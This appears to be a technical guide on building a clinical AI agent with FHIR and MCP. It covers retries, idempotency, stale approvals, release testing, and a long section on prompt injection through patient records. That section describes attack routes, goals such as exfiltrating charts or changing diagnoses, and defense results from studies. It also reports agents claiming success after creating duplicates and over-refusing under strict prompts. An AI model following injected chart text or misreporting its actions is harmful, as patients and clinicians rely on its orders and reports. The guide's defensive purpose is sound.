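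Error messages also need to reach the model intact. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that checks an agent's tool calls and recovers from failures. In one set of tests, the program replaced detailed errors about search terms with a general message that verification had failed. Qwen3.5-9B kept sending invalid requests, and its successes fell from 481 of 732 tests to 297.

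### Slow value-set expansions

Retrying doesn't help when a request is too large. On a terminology server, this mostly happens when an agent asks for every code in a large value set. HL7's *Extension*, which defines a marker for incomplete expansions, gives 10,000 codes as a typical server limit, but some servers have much lower limits. Burgos Herrera (2021), in *hapi-fhir-jpaserver-starter ValueSet $expand*, reported that a server refused to expand all of ICD-10-CM because it exceeded a maximum of 1,000 codes. Requesting only ten codes produced the same error, but with the maximum given as ten.

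After a timeout, it is worth trying a narrower search once, which is also the remedy for a `too-costly` error. If the agent only needs to check one code, it can use validation instead. If the clinic uses a large list every day, a conventional program can expand it overnight and store the result with its version.

A timed-out validation needs the same care as a timed-out allergy search. If the drafting tool's `terminology.is_active` check returns false on a timeout, the agent receives the message "this code is not active" about a valid code and may look for a different one. The tool should return "could not check this code" and stop.

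### A timed-out write may have succeeded

Suppose the harness sends the draft order for a repeat potassium test at 02:10:00 and gives up at 02:10:30. The request may never have reached the record server. The server may have saved the order at 02:10:02 and the reply got lost. Or the request may still be in flight, waiting in a queue, and the server will save it at 02:11:30. The harness sees the same timeout in all three cases. The number of orders in the chart depends on what it does next:

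| What happened to the first request | Send it again immediately | Search first, send again if nothing is there | Send it again with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | 1 order | 1 order | 1 order |
| The server saved it but the reply got lost | 2 orders | 1 order | 1 order |
| The server saves it 90 seconds after it was sent | 2 orders | 2 orders | 1 order |

The key in the last column is an idempotency key, a unique label for one intended action. Both requests include it, and the server performs the action only once per key. This makes the write idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect.

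Dr. Lee will probably notice two draft orders for a blood test, which are a nuisance, but two active orders for a potassium-lowering drug could push the patient's potassium dangerously low.

Searching for the record before retrying a write, also called reading back, works well if the reply was lost. Zhan and colleagues simulated 60 such cases with nine configurations of small models. With ordinary retries, Qwen3-8B created 51 duplicates. With their recovery program, which compares matching records before and after the write, no configuration created any. But when searches temporarily could not find the saved record, the program failed in all 60 cases with each of the four models they tested.

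In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how often models duplicate an action when a call does not finish, using 25,930 runs on simulated services such as billing, email and support tickets. When a reply was lost, the strongest models, instructed to carry out each action exactly once, created duplicates in only 0.5% of runs because they checked before retrying. That rate rose to 56% when the request was still in flight.

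Li also proved that checking alone cannot solve this. If a request never arrives, the agent can finish the job only by sending it again. If the request is merely late, every search gives the same empty result until the server processes it, so the agent sends it again in that case too and creates a duplicate. Waiting helps only if the clinic knows the longest possible delay:

```
earliest safe check = time of timeout
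                    + longest time a request can stay in flight
                    + longest time before a new record appears in searches
```

If these delays are 60 and 10 seconds, the harness has to wait 70 seconds after the timeout. Few services publish these delays. In Li's tests with delays of up to two hours, even waiting an hour per run prevented fewer duplicates than using keys.

When every service accepted keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates happened because an agent left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry. A prompt's wording alone can cause an agent to use the wrong key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on simulated software tasks in which it had a valid key and an extra one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the extra one an "Alternative key string", but in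 only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two related models always chose correctly.

The harness should therefore create the key and handle the retry without involving the model. Written instructions to the model are a weak substitute. Zhan and colleagues compared agents given recovery instructions with a program that handled recovery using the same tools. In tests with faults, three of the four models succeeded 51% to 69% of the time with the instructions and 72% to 92% of the time with the program. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no clear difference.

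Retrying inside the tool also avoids a conflict with the limit of one draft order per run. If the model had to call the tool again after a timeout, the harness would block the second call, and the patient might end up with no order.

### Conditional create in FHIR

FHIR has no general idempotency key, but conditional create can do the same job. The client adds a search to its request, and the server creates the record only if the search finds nothing:

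```
POST [base]/ServiceRequest
If-None-Exist: identifier=[clinic-agent]|repeat-k-obs-7731

{
  "resourceType": "ServiceRequest",
  "identifier": [{
    "system": "[clinic-agent]",
    "value": "repeat-k-obs-7731"
  }],
  "status": "draft",
  "intent": "order",
  "subject": {"reference": "Patient/ex-204"},
  "code": {"coding": [{"code": "2823-3"}]}
}
```

| Orders that match | Server's reply | What the harness does |
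|---|---|---|
| None | 201, order created | Records the new order |
| One | 200, existing order returned | Records that order and does not send another |
| Several | 412, request refused | Asks a person to remove the duplicates |

In the FHIR developers' discussion *Request Idempotency* (2020), Michael Lawley advised implementers to decide what makes a record unique and search for that. Searching by patient and test code alone is too broad. If patient ex-204 had a potassium test last year, the server would find that order, create nothing and return 200. The agent would then report a new order that doesn't exist.

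Here the key comes from `obs-7731`, the potassium result that prompted the order. If the program that starts the nightly runs crashes and restarts, the new run produces the same key and cannot add a second order. A key based on the run's number would change with each run and let the duplicate through. If Dr. Lee wants another test later, the clinic needs a deliberate way to issue a new key.

HL7 labels conditional create as trial use and does not expect every server to support it. A server that ignores the extra header will create a duplicate without warning, so staff should send the same test order twice and count the orders created. They should also send two copies at once, because the server might search for an existing order on behalf of both requests before it saves either one. If the server fails these tests, Fire Arrow's advice to require a key on every write tool still applies, but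 the MCP server has to store the keys and block repeats. The stored keys won't show whether the record server acted on a request that timed out.

Reading back also requires permission to search for orders, which the agent doesn't yet have. The clinic should change `patient/ServiceRequest.c` to `patient/ServiceRequest.crs`, and do the same for messages if the vendor supports it. The drafting tool can use the extra permission without giving the model a way to search all orders.

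If the harness still can't find out what happened, it should stop and put "draft order may exist" in the handover notice, along with the key so that staff can search for the order. It shouldn't rely on the model to report the problem, because in Li's tests, agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had created a duplicate.

### Timeouts and cancellation in MCP

Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends a timeout for every request. A server can send progress messages during a long job, and the client may reset the timeout each time one arrives. The client should still enforce a maximum wait, or a faulty server could keep it waiting forever.

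When a request times out, the client should cancel it, but cancelling doesn't undo work already done. The work may finish before the cancellation arrives, and a server may ignore the cancellation if it cannot stop the work. For the draft order, the MCP server may already have passed the request to the record server, which does not handle MCP messages. The client should also ignore any reply that arrives after it cancels, so it may discard the only message confirming the order.

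Over HTTP, the server must treat a closed connection as a cancellation, even if a brief network fault caused it, according to Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026). Since the July release, a client can't reconnect to the old reply. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires the client to send the call again with a new request identifier. Because the identifier changes, the tool needs a separate idempotency key.

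An optional extension called Tasks would suit slow jobs such as a large value-set expansion. It lets the server return a handle immediately, and the client then checks on the job at intervals. If the harness saves the handle, it can resume checking after a crash without starting the job again. For writes, the tool still needs a key, because the reply containing the handle can also get lost. The client can ask to cancel a task, but the server doesn't have to stop the work.

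### Approvals that go out of date

An approval can also arrive too late to be safe. Suppose a different agent asks Dr. Lee at 08:00 to approve activating the draft order for the repeat potassium test, based on the result of 5.9. At 08:30 a colleague changes the draft to urgent, and at 08:45 a new result of 6.4 arrives. If Dr. Lee approves the original request at 09:00, the agent could overwrite the urgent order with a routine one.

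FHIR's version check prevents the overwrite. The agent read version 3 of the order, so its update names that version:

```
PUT [base]/ServiceRequest/order-88
If-Match: W/"3"
```

The colleague's change created version 4, so the server refuses the update with a 412 error. HL7 notes that many existing systems don't track versions, so staff also need to test whether their server does.

The version check covers only the order. If the colleague had not changed the draft, it would still be at version 3, and the server would accept the update despite the new result of 6.4. So the harness also has to repeat the reads that supported the request and compare the results with those Dr. Lee saw.

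Gerlach and Fischer (2026), in *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents*, built such a check for medical devices in September. Their gateway lets an agent read simulated patient monitors and ventilators and propose changes, such as setting a ventilator's oxygen level to 45%. Each proposal has an expiry time, and a version number and data fingerprint tie it to the device's state when it was made. When someone approves the proposal, the gateway checks the current state again, and the approver cannot override a mismatch.

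In separate tests, the gateway rejected one proposal because it was based on version 1 of the device's state when version 2 was current, and another because it was based on a reading more than five seconds old. All 14 tests of changing device states and all seven tests of approvals gave the expected results, which shows that the checks work in software. The study does not show that they suit a busy ward, because the gateway never carries out an approved change and no clinicians used it.

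A clinic would do better to list the changes that cancel an approval for each action than to copy the rule that any change cancels it. A patient's chart changes whenever a nurse records a temperature, so under that rule Dr. Lee would have to approve the same order repeatedly. For the repeat test, the changes that matter are a new potassium result, a change to the patient's medicines, and another order for the same test.

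Approvals should also expire after a set time, even if nothing in the record has changed, because the patient's condition may have changed. For a potassium of 5.9, an approval that has waited a day is too old. When an approval expires, the harness must alert someone, because the abnormal result still needs attention.

### Time settings for the potassium review

Because Dr. Lee signs the drafts after the run, only a request for older laboratory results can pause the potassium agent. These settings are starting points, which the clinic should adjust after timing its own servers:

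| Clock | Setting | When time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Record read, one attempt | 20 seconds | Try again after 2 seconds, then after 4 |
| Record read, all attempts | 75 seconds | Return "unknown" |
| Terminology call, one attempt | 10 seconds | Try once more after 2 seconds |
| Terminology call, all attempts | 25 seconds | Do not draft the order |
| Draft order or message, one attempt | 30 seconds | Search for the key, then resend once with the same key |
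| Draft order or message, all steps | 120 seconds | Report that the draft may exist |
| Model response, all attempts | 60 seconds | Stop and hand over |
| Approval to read older results | 2 minutes | Refuse the read and list the results as not seen |
| Session | 15 minutes | Stop and hand over |
| Access token | At least 20 minutes left at the start | Get a new token before starting |
| Unsigned draft order | 4 hours | Alert the clinician on duty |

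The session limit has to cover a normal five-turn run in which every call is as slow as the settings allow. If the three record reads run at the same time, the total is:

```
record reads                     75 s
terminology calls     2 × 25  =  50 s
drafts                2 × 120 = 240 s
model responses       5 × 60  = 300 s
total                           665 s
```

A two-minute wait for approval brings the total to 785 seconds, which fits within the 900-second session. A run that needs all 12 turns, with slow servers throughout, would not fit, but a person should take over such a run anyway.

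The harness shouldn't start a write during the last two minutes of a session, because it might not have time to confirm whether the write succeeded. A conventional program sends the four-hour alert for an unsigned draft, since the agent has finished by then. The same program marks the draft as out of date as soon as a new potassium result arrives.

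## Protecting the agent from instructions hidden in patient records

The model behind the potassium agent receives the clinic's prompt and the patient's chart as one stream of text, and it can treat part of the chart as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes the direct form, in which the user types the instruction. The false claims of approval that Lee and colleagues tested are one example. In the indirect form, the instruction arrives in the data, and the clinician who starts the agent may never see it.

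### Who can write text that the agent reads

| Text in the chart | Who can add to it |
|---|---|
| Portal message | The patient, or anyone using the patient's account |
| Referral letter | Another organization, or someone posing as one |
| Scanned document | Whoever produced or altered the original |
| Copied note | The author of the earlier note, whose text may pass through many later ones |
| Comment on a result or prescription | Laboratory and pharmacy staff, or the systems they use |

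A person checking these documents may miss hidden instructions because a scanned letter that contains them can look normal on screen. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* explains that instructions can be hidden in images, file metadata, blank space or zero-width characters.

Hidden instructions are more dangerous when the agent that reads them can also act. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested in PhysicianBench had tools to read clinical notes and to create medication orders, referrals and patient messages, so a sentence in a note could lead directly to an order.

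The potassium agent reads only laboratory results, medicines and diagnoses, which removes most of this risk. But those records can include free-text comments, so the clinic's read tools should leave the comments out. A laboratory may use a comment to report that a sample was hemolyzed, so the tool can keep that information by turning it into a yes-or-no field.

### Commands and false clinical statements

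A false clinical statement can mislead an agent even if it contains no injected command, such as an instruction to open another chart or send data to an outside address. For example, a portal message might contain the false claim that another clinic repeated the potassium test and found a normal level. An agent that believes this may skip the repeat test without breaking any rule. The patient may have written the message in good faith after misreading a result, so a clinic needs protection against false statements even if nobody attacks it.

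*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how false statements affect models' answers to 10,932 medical questions, without tool use. Adding one false claim in support of a wrong answer cut average accuracy across 11 model configurations from 71.1% to 38.0%. Models got 51.5% of the questions they had originally answered correctly wrong. Claims attributed to an authority, such as a guideline or discharge note, did the most damage, raising this share to 69.5%. The share fell to 18.7% when the prompt also contained a true statement supporting the right answer, and false ones supporting each of the others. An agent that reads patient messages should therefore also receive the relevant laboratory results.

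Commercial models have the same weakness. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, injected text, including fabricated evidence, succeeded in 102 of 108 simulated patient dialogues.

### Harm from injected text in answers

A changed answer may be harmless or dangerous, so Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, graded clinical harm on a scale from 0 to 4. Their benchmark has 9,697 items. Most are ordinary or ambiguous questions, but 644 have injected text in the user's question and 582 have it in a retrieved document, such as a false guideline update. They tested 13 open models on a held-out tenth of the items. The models only wrote answers and had no tools. These are the ranges across models without any defense:

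| Location of injected text | Severe harm (3 or 4) | Moderate or severe harm (2 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| User's question | 64.2% to 98.5% | 74.6% to 100% |
| Retrieved document | 1.6% to 64.1% | 53.1% to 92.2% |

The retrieved-document rates are more relevant to chart text, but they may be too high. A second model graded the answers, and Lee, Jang and Choi counted any misformatted grade as harmful. About 27% of grades were misformatted across runs with and without defenses. Each model was tested on only 64 retrieved-document cases. Every case included the injected document, so the rates don't show how often such a document would reach a model in practice. The models, including Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, are also old.

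Using several agents to review a case doesn't reliably help. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) added one passage to each of 591 medical exam questions and tested only the answers. Of the eight kinds of passage, two gave the model a command and six used persuasion, such as citing a consensus of experts. They counted an attack as successful if it changed a correct answer to the attacker's chosen wrong one.

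With Llama-3.3-70B, attacks succeeded in 52.2% of cases against a single model and 60.9% against MDAgents, a system that assigns harder cases to a team of agents. With Qwen3.8-27B, the rates were 28.7% and 26.8%. A team can correct one member's mistake only if the others disagree, but here every agent read the same injected passage. In the Llama teams, most agents agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of records without an attack and in almost two-thirds of records with one.

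### Injected text when the agent has tools

In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) used synthetic patients and five small models to test live tool calls in a working application that writes hospital reports. In the original version, a single agent had every tool and all the data, and users could alter its prompts in transit. Kearns redesigned the application using a risk-management framework called TRiSM. The new version builds prompts on the server, divides the work among four agents, gives each agent a list of permitted tools and screens incoming text.

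Kearns wrote 20 attacks for each of three routes. One used free-text fields in the patient's record, another used notes attached to reference X-rays, and the third altered web requests. The redesign closed the third route completely, so the original version faced 60 attacks per model and the new one 40, for 500 trials in total. Success fell from 42% to 25% for the free-text fields and from 31% to 10% for the X-ray notes. The attacker's goal made a large difference:

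| Goal, for the two remaining routes | Original | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse a tool | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report | 40.0% | 0% |
| Reveal data or hidden instructions | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Change the diagnosis through X-ray notes | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Change the diagnosis through free-text fields | 76.7% | 73.3% |

In six of the seven tool-misuse trials that the redesign stopped, the model still attempted the call, but the list of permitted tools blocked it. Such a list cannot stop an agent from writing a wrong diagnosis, because writing diagnoses is part of its job. Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded, 32 changed the report's Covid-19 finding.

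The study compares two complete designs, so it can't show how much each control contributed. Kearns also wrote the attacks, scored the results alone and sorted them by goal after seeing them.

Larger models are also vulnerable. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran live attacks on agents in a simulated hospital. Indirect attacks succeeded in 16.6% of trials against Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and in 62.1% against GPT-OSS-120B in OpenAI's toolkit. The six other combinations of model and toolkit fell in between. Even the most resistant agent failed 60% of the tests designed to make it ignore an allergy. An automated attacker had refined the attacks against another model beforehand, so these rates reflect the risk from determined attacks, not from an ordinary chart.

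### Marking chart text as data

The simplest defense is to put markers around chart text, label its source and tell the model not to follow instructions inside it. Sakib and colleagues compared markers with PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and remove injected text, and with their own claim-checking method. The table shows how often attacks succeeded. MedAgents is a system in which specialist agents discuss a case until they agree.

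| System | No defense | Markers | PromptArmor | Checking claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, Qwen | 28.7% | 30.3% | 14.3% | 4.1% |
| MDAgents, Qwen | 26.8% | 27.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% |
| MedAgents, Qwen | 21.7% | 18.4% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| Single model, Llama | 52.2% | 53.6% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| MDAgents, Llama | 60.9% | 62.0% | 23.9% | 7.4% |

Markers made little difference. PromptArmor stopped nearly all the commands but missed many persuasive notes, and it flagged none of the texts from MedMisBench or MPIB. Kearns found a similar pattern with a screen that compared text with known attack phrases. The screen rejected two of the 20 free-text attacks, both generic commands to override earlier instructions, and missed instructions written as clinical notes.

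Markers barely reduce accuracy, but stricter prompts can make a model refuse legitimate work. In MPIB, a prompt that told models to prioritize system instructions over retrieved text raised Meditron-70B's refusals of harmless questions from 16.0% to 33.3%. With injected documents, the prompt reduced severe harm for five of the 13 models and increased it for the other eight. Two detectors that Sakib and colleagues tested reject the whole record when they flag it, so even a correct flag would leave a patient with high potassium without a review.

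The clinic should still label the source of each text, because the label also helps the clinician who reads the agent's summary.

### Checking claims against findings

Models are better at judging a suspicious claim separately than at resisting it while they answer a question. When Sakib and colleagues asked models that had followed an injection to check the passage against the patient's findings, they rejected it in 84% to 89% of cases. The researchers built their defense on this result:

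1. A small model labels each sentence as a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or as a judgment, such as a diagnosis or recommendation.
2. A second model checks whether any judgment supports the system's answer. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the second model compares each judgment with the findings alone.
4. The program removes unsupported judgments, and the system answers again.

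The defense lowered attack success to between 3.7% and 7.4%. An attacker who could see each answer and rewrite the passage up to five times still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the defense.

The defense's main drawback is that it also removes true information. When the researchers added a correct expert note to each question, the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen rose from 89% to 98%, but with the defense it reached only 93%. On the hardest questions, a correct note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the defense reduced that to 52%. The checking model tends to remove true statements that it can't confirm, so the loss is greatest where a specialist's note would help most.

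The method also assumes that the findings are true. A portal message that falsely reports a normal potassium result would probably count as a finding, since the labeling rules include reported test results. The agent could then use the false result as evidence.

For the potassium review, a fixed rule is better. The harness should accept potassium values only from laboratory results on the record server and treat a value in a message as an unverified report. The drawback is that a genuine result from another clinic has no effect until staff obtain and enter it. Kearns proposes a related method, not yet tested by Kearns, in which a program inserts clinical values into the report after the model has finished writing and checks the model's statements against them.

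### Fixing the patient and blocking outward channels

The potassium agent's tools take the patient from the session, so an injected command can't direct them to another chart. The harness should also start a new conversation for each patient. Kearns's original application reused one conversation across requests, which let an injected instruction retrieve another patient's report. Patient records leaked in seven trials with the original design and in none with the redesign.

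Limiting each session to one patient's chart also prevents legitimate comparisons. An agent reviewing a newborn's chart, for example, may need the mother's. The clinic can have a person choose the second chart and start a session that covers both.

Rules enforced outside the model can protect the agent much more effectively. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) examines 88 safety rules for record agents, including a limit of one patient per session. Another team had already coded 23 of the rules by hand. Requests designed to manipulate the agent led it to break at least one of those 23 rules in 78% of runs when it could make general web requests, and in 62% when it had narrower tools. With the rules enforced, the rate was 0%, because the software blocked every call that broke one.

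Mondl and colleagues then used a model to turn more of the 88 rules into code and replayed recorded runs against them. The larger set blocked 94% to 100% of the runs that tried to write anything, including ordinary runs. The rules that applied most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing, steps a working system could add. A clinic should still test each rule on normal work before enforcing it, or staff may turn them all off.

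Channels that can send data out need similar treatment. According to *Caging the Agents* (2026), an instruction to send query results to an outside address "succeeds silently" if nothing restricts where the agent can connect. The potassium agent already has no web, email or command-line tools, but an image link in its report may still send data to an outside server when someone opens the report. With Kearns's original design, three of the five models included such a link after an attack through altered web requests. The clinic should therefore display the agent's summaries and messages as plain text. Together, these restrictions mean that the agent can't look up new drug information online, and patients can't click a link to book their test unless the harness adds it from a fixed list.

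### Separating the reader from the writer

If the clinic wants the agent to use portal messages, it can give the reading to a separate model that has no tools. This model fills in a short form, and the model that drafts orders sees only the form:

```json
{
  "symptoms": ["palpitations"],
  "medicine_change_mentioned": false,
  "outside_test_mentioned": true,
  "clinician_should_read": true
}
```

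The harness rejects extra fields and any symptom that isn't on the clinic's list. An injected command can still mislead the reading model, but the form has no field that could carry a command to the drafting model.

A free-text summary would be much less safe, since the reading model could copy the injected text into it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that passes a doctor's diagnosis to the patient. Even if the doctor is reliable, the patient's text could change how the chatbot presents the diagnosis.

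Kearns's results fit this reasoning. In the redesign, the X-ray notes reached the report-writing agent only through another agent's structured output, and instructions hidden in them changed the diagnosis 20% of the time, down from 48%. The patient's free-text fields still reached that agent directly, and the success rate of instructions hidden there barely fell. Kearns suggests that this difference in routing may explain the results, but did not log how each agent handled the text.

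The form can still contain false answers, so the clinic should limit what those answers can change. A portal message may make the review more urgent or prompt a clinician to read the original, but it should never cancel a repeat test.

The drafting model also loses useful detail. Salt substitutes often contain potassium, so a patient who mentions using one may have explained the high result. If the form has no field for this, the agent's summary will omit it. Setting `clinician_should_read` to true for every message that doesn't fit the form helps, but the clinician then has to read those messages.

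The separation in Kearns's redesign also added 7 to 22 seconds to the median time for an ordinary report and raised the report's cost by 5% to 20%. CaMeL, a stricter design, sets the agent's plan from the user's request alone, so text retrieved later can't change the plan. Kearns notes that CaMeL solved most tasks in a general benchmark but lost some usefulness. It would suit the potassium review better than an open-ended investigation because the review's plan is predictable.

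### One injected message in the potassium review

Suppose the clinic skips this separation and gives the potassium agent a tool for reading portal messages. Someone using ex-204's account then sends a message with several commands and a false claim that another clinic found a normal potassium level. If the model follows the commands and believes the claim, the other settings have these effects:

| Intended effect of the message | Relevant setting | Result |
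|---|---|---|
| Open another patient's chart | The token and tools cover only ex-204 | Blocked |
| Prescribe a drug | The token has no write scope for medicines | Blocked, but the summary may recommend the drug |
| Send the chart to an outside address | The agent has no web, email or command-line tool | Blocked |
| Put private details in the reply | Dr. Lee edits and sends the message | Stopped only if Dr. Lee notices |
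| Prevent the repeat test | No permission applies | The agent may draft no order |

Narrow scopes and tools block the first three effects even if the model is completely misled. Approval is weaker protection, and it can't catch an order that the agent never drafted, as with the missing orders in PhysicianBench. The separate program that alerts the clinician to high results still works because it doesn't read messages. Its alert should clearly show "no repeat test drafted" when none has been.

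Turn limits and timeouts do very little to stop these attacks. Adding private details to the draft message takes one call, which the agent would make anyway, and skipping the repeat test takes none. Both fit within 12 turns and 15 minutes. The limit of one draft message doesn't help either, because the private details can go in that message. These limits are more useful against an attack that needs many calls, such as copying hundreds of results.

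An agent may also recognize the attack only after acting on it. Chen and colleagues found that agents in OpenAI's and Google's toolkits often carried out a harmful action and then refused the request in their reply, probably because they sent several calls at once. If the potassium agent reports that it ignored a suspicious message, staff should still check the record for new drafts.

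## Testing the settings before release and auditing them in use

Someone can configure these settings wrongly, or the software that enforces them can fail. If a deny rule misspells a tool's name, for example, nobody may notice until the agent uses the tool. The clinic therefore has to test its settings before release and keep checking them afterwards.

### Four stages of release

1. The agent works in a copy of the record system that holds only synthetic patients. Staff let it save drafts and break things on purpose.
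2. The agent reads real charts, but the harness stores its proposed orders and messages where no clinician sees them. Staff later compare them with what the clinicians did.
3. A few clinicians use the agent, and another reviewer checks every run against the chart.
4. The clinic adds clinicians in groups, and the reviewer checks a sample of runs.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) calls the propose-only stage a shadow deployment and recommends it because nobody acts on the output. The model's provider still receives real patient data, so the contracts must be in place first. This stage also can't show whether the record server would accept the agent's orders. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the MedAgentBench benchmark checks write requests without executing them, so it has the same gap. Staff can partly fill the gap by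 replaying the proposed orders in the test copy with the patients' details replaced.

Propose-only runs don't show how clinicians will use the drafts. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) therefore advises against going live just because this stage succeeded. Each move to a new stage needs acceptance criteria set in advance, named clinical and technical owners, and a way to return to the previous stage.

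In stages 3 and 4, Dr. Lee signs the potassium agent's drafts as usual. The extra reviewer looks for problems that the drafts don't show, such as a missed result or an unnecessary read.

Duke University Health System released an agent called Scout in similar steps. Scout searches one patient's record and answers questions with citations. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial in late 2025, a limited launch that began during the trial, and a four-month security review. In July 2026 Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts and required a short training course before first use.

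The trial went well, but later checks still found faults:

- Security reviewers could not extract another patient's data, but they found that Duke needed a way to verify Scout's logs independently.
- Clinicians testing a discharge-summary task found that the model sometimes misread doses and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible. The developers told Scout to copy medication details word for word and banned dose calculations.
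- Developers found that a search could fail partway and leave Scout to answer without evidence. They added two tests for this, which run before every deployment.

Scout searches records and drafts text, so its release offers less guidance for agents that create orders. Yeh and colleagues also lacked a complete list of incidents, so nobody can tell how many faults reached users.

### Fault tests

Staff can cause a failure in the test copy and check what the agent and harness do. Each test should break only one thing, so that staff know which fault caused a bad result.

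| Fault | How staff cause it | Correct behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Denied call | Block the diagnoses tool | The agent does not seek the data another way, and the approval screen lists diagnoses as not seen |
| Expired token | Revoke the token after the first turn | The harness gets a new token for the same patient and scopes, or stops and hands over |
| Slow terminology server | Delay every reply by 15 seconds | The harness tries twice, no draft order appears, and the summary explains why |
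| Shortened result | Give the patient 312 results since June | The tool returns the newest 50 with an "incomplete" status |
| Limit reached | Set the turn limit to four | The handover notice lists the drafts already saved |
| Wrong-patient request | Request ex-205's chart with ex-204's token | The record server refuses and logs the attempt |
| Lost reply | Drop the server's reply after it saves the order | The chart holds exactly one order |
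| Changed tool | Edit the laboratory tool's definition | The harness suspends the stored approval |
| None | Run the normal review | One correct order, one message and a summary |

The normal run matters because an agent that never drafts anything would pass several of the other tests.

Staff should send requests for the wrong patient's record themselves, because a well-behaved model may never try it. A fixed rule should produce the same result every time, so a few such requests are enough. The model's behavior varies, so testing it takes many more runs.

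The checks should read the chart and the logs, and use the agent's summary only to test the summary itself. A test for the slow terminology server might look like this:

```python
def test_slow_terminology_server():
    terminology.delay_replies(seconds=15)   # each attempt allows 10
    run = start_agent(patient="ex-204")

    assert terminology.max_attempts_per_call(run) == 2
    assert record.new_orders("ex-204") == []
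    assert not record.message_mentions_new_order("ex-204")
    assert "repeat test not drafted" in run.summary
```

The third check catches an easily missed error, where the agent drafts a message telling the patient about an order it failed to draft.

Once the tests of individual faults all pass, staff can test faults that are likely to happen together, such as a lost reply just before the session ends.

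### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose the agent completes 300 independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. For any reasonably large number of runs without a failure, a quick estimate of this bound is:

```
upper bound ≈ 3 / number of independent runs
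```

A hospital system that runs 1,000 sessions a day could then have this many failures:

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 100 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 10 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1 |

If 300 test runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't rule out 10 failures a day at 1,000 runs a day, or about 3,650 a year. If one of the 300 runs fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%, or 16 failures a day.

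The acceptable number of failures depends on their kind. Ten missing summaries a day would be a nuisance, but far more tolerable than ten orders in the wrong chart, so the clinic should count each kind separately. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office agents, likewise scores safety and task success separately. The clinic should rely on enforced rules to prevent the worst failures, because test runs alone can't show that a very rare failure is rare enough.

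Duke requires at least 30 evaluated runs before about 6 to 20 people can share a saved Scout prompt. Even if all 30 succeed, the true failure rate could be nearly 10%. This standard may be acceptable when users can check each citation, but it would be far too weak for placing orders automatically. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated Duke's thresholds.

### Why repeated runs are weaker evidence

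The calculation above assumes 300 independent runs. Running the agent 30 times on each of ten synthetic patients also produces 300 runs, but they reveal much less. If none of the ten has kidney failure, the runs can't show how the agent handles a patient who does.

Repeated runs of the same task also tend to end the same way. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It failed every attempt on 83 tasks, succeeded every time on 10, and had mixed results on only 35.

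A standard formula estimates how many independent runs a repeated test is worth. The correlation in it measures how closely results for the same patient agree, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for always. A pilot for ClawsBench found a correlation of 0.48. With that value, the ten-patient test gives:

```
effective runs = total runs / (1 + (runs per patient − 1) × correlation)
               = 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.48)
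               ≈ 20
```

Twenty runs without a failure give an upper bound of about 14% on the failure rate. This is only a rough guide, because the correlation for clinical failures could be quite different. If every patient's runs always agreed, the test would count as only ten independent runs and the bound would be about 26%.

The clinic should therefore run 300 different synthetic patients once each, then repeat a few to check the agent's consistency. For coding tests, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) similarly recommends two or three runs per problem in a pilot, then spending the remaining budget on new problems. The results provide evidence only about patients like those tested. If the program that generates the patients never includes a kidney transplant, a larger sample from it won't show how the agent handles one.

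### Safety failures in HealthCraft

Published benchmarks can help a clinic decide what to test. Dent (2026), in *HealthCraft*, built a simulated emergency department with FHIR records and 24 MCP tools. Its 195 tasks have 2,255 yes-or-no criteria, of which 515 are safety-critical. One task type, for example, checks that the agent doesn't order a blood thinner for a patient who may have a torn aorta. A run passes only if it meets every criterion, and each model attempted every task three times:

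| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in a single run | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| Passed in all three runs | 13.8% | 3.1% |
| Runs with a safety failure | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| Multi-step tasks passed in a single run | 1.0% | 0% |

A missing check before a hospital transfer can count as a safety failure, so safety failure rates of about a third don't mean that about a third of runs would have injured someone. On the multi-step tasks, the agents often met around half of the criteria but failed a required safety check.

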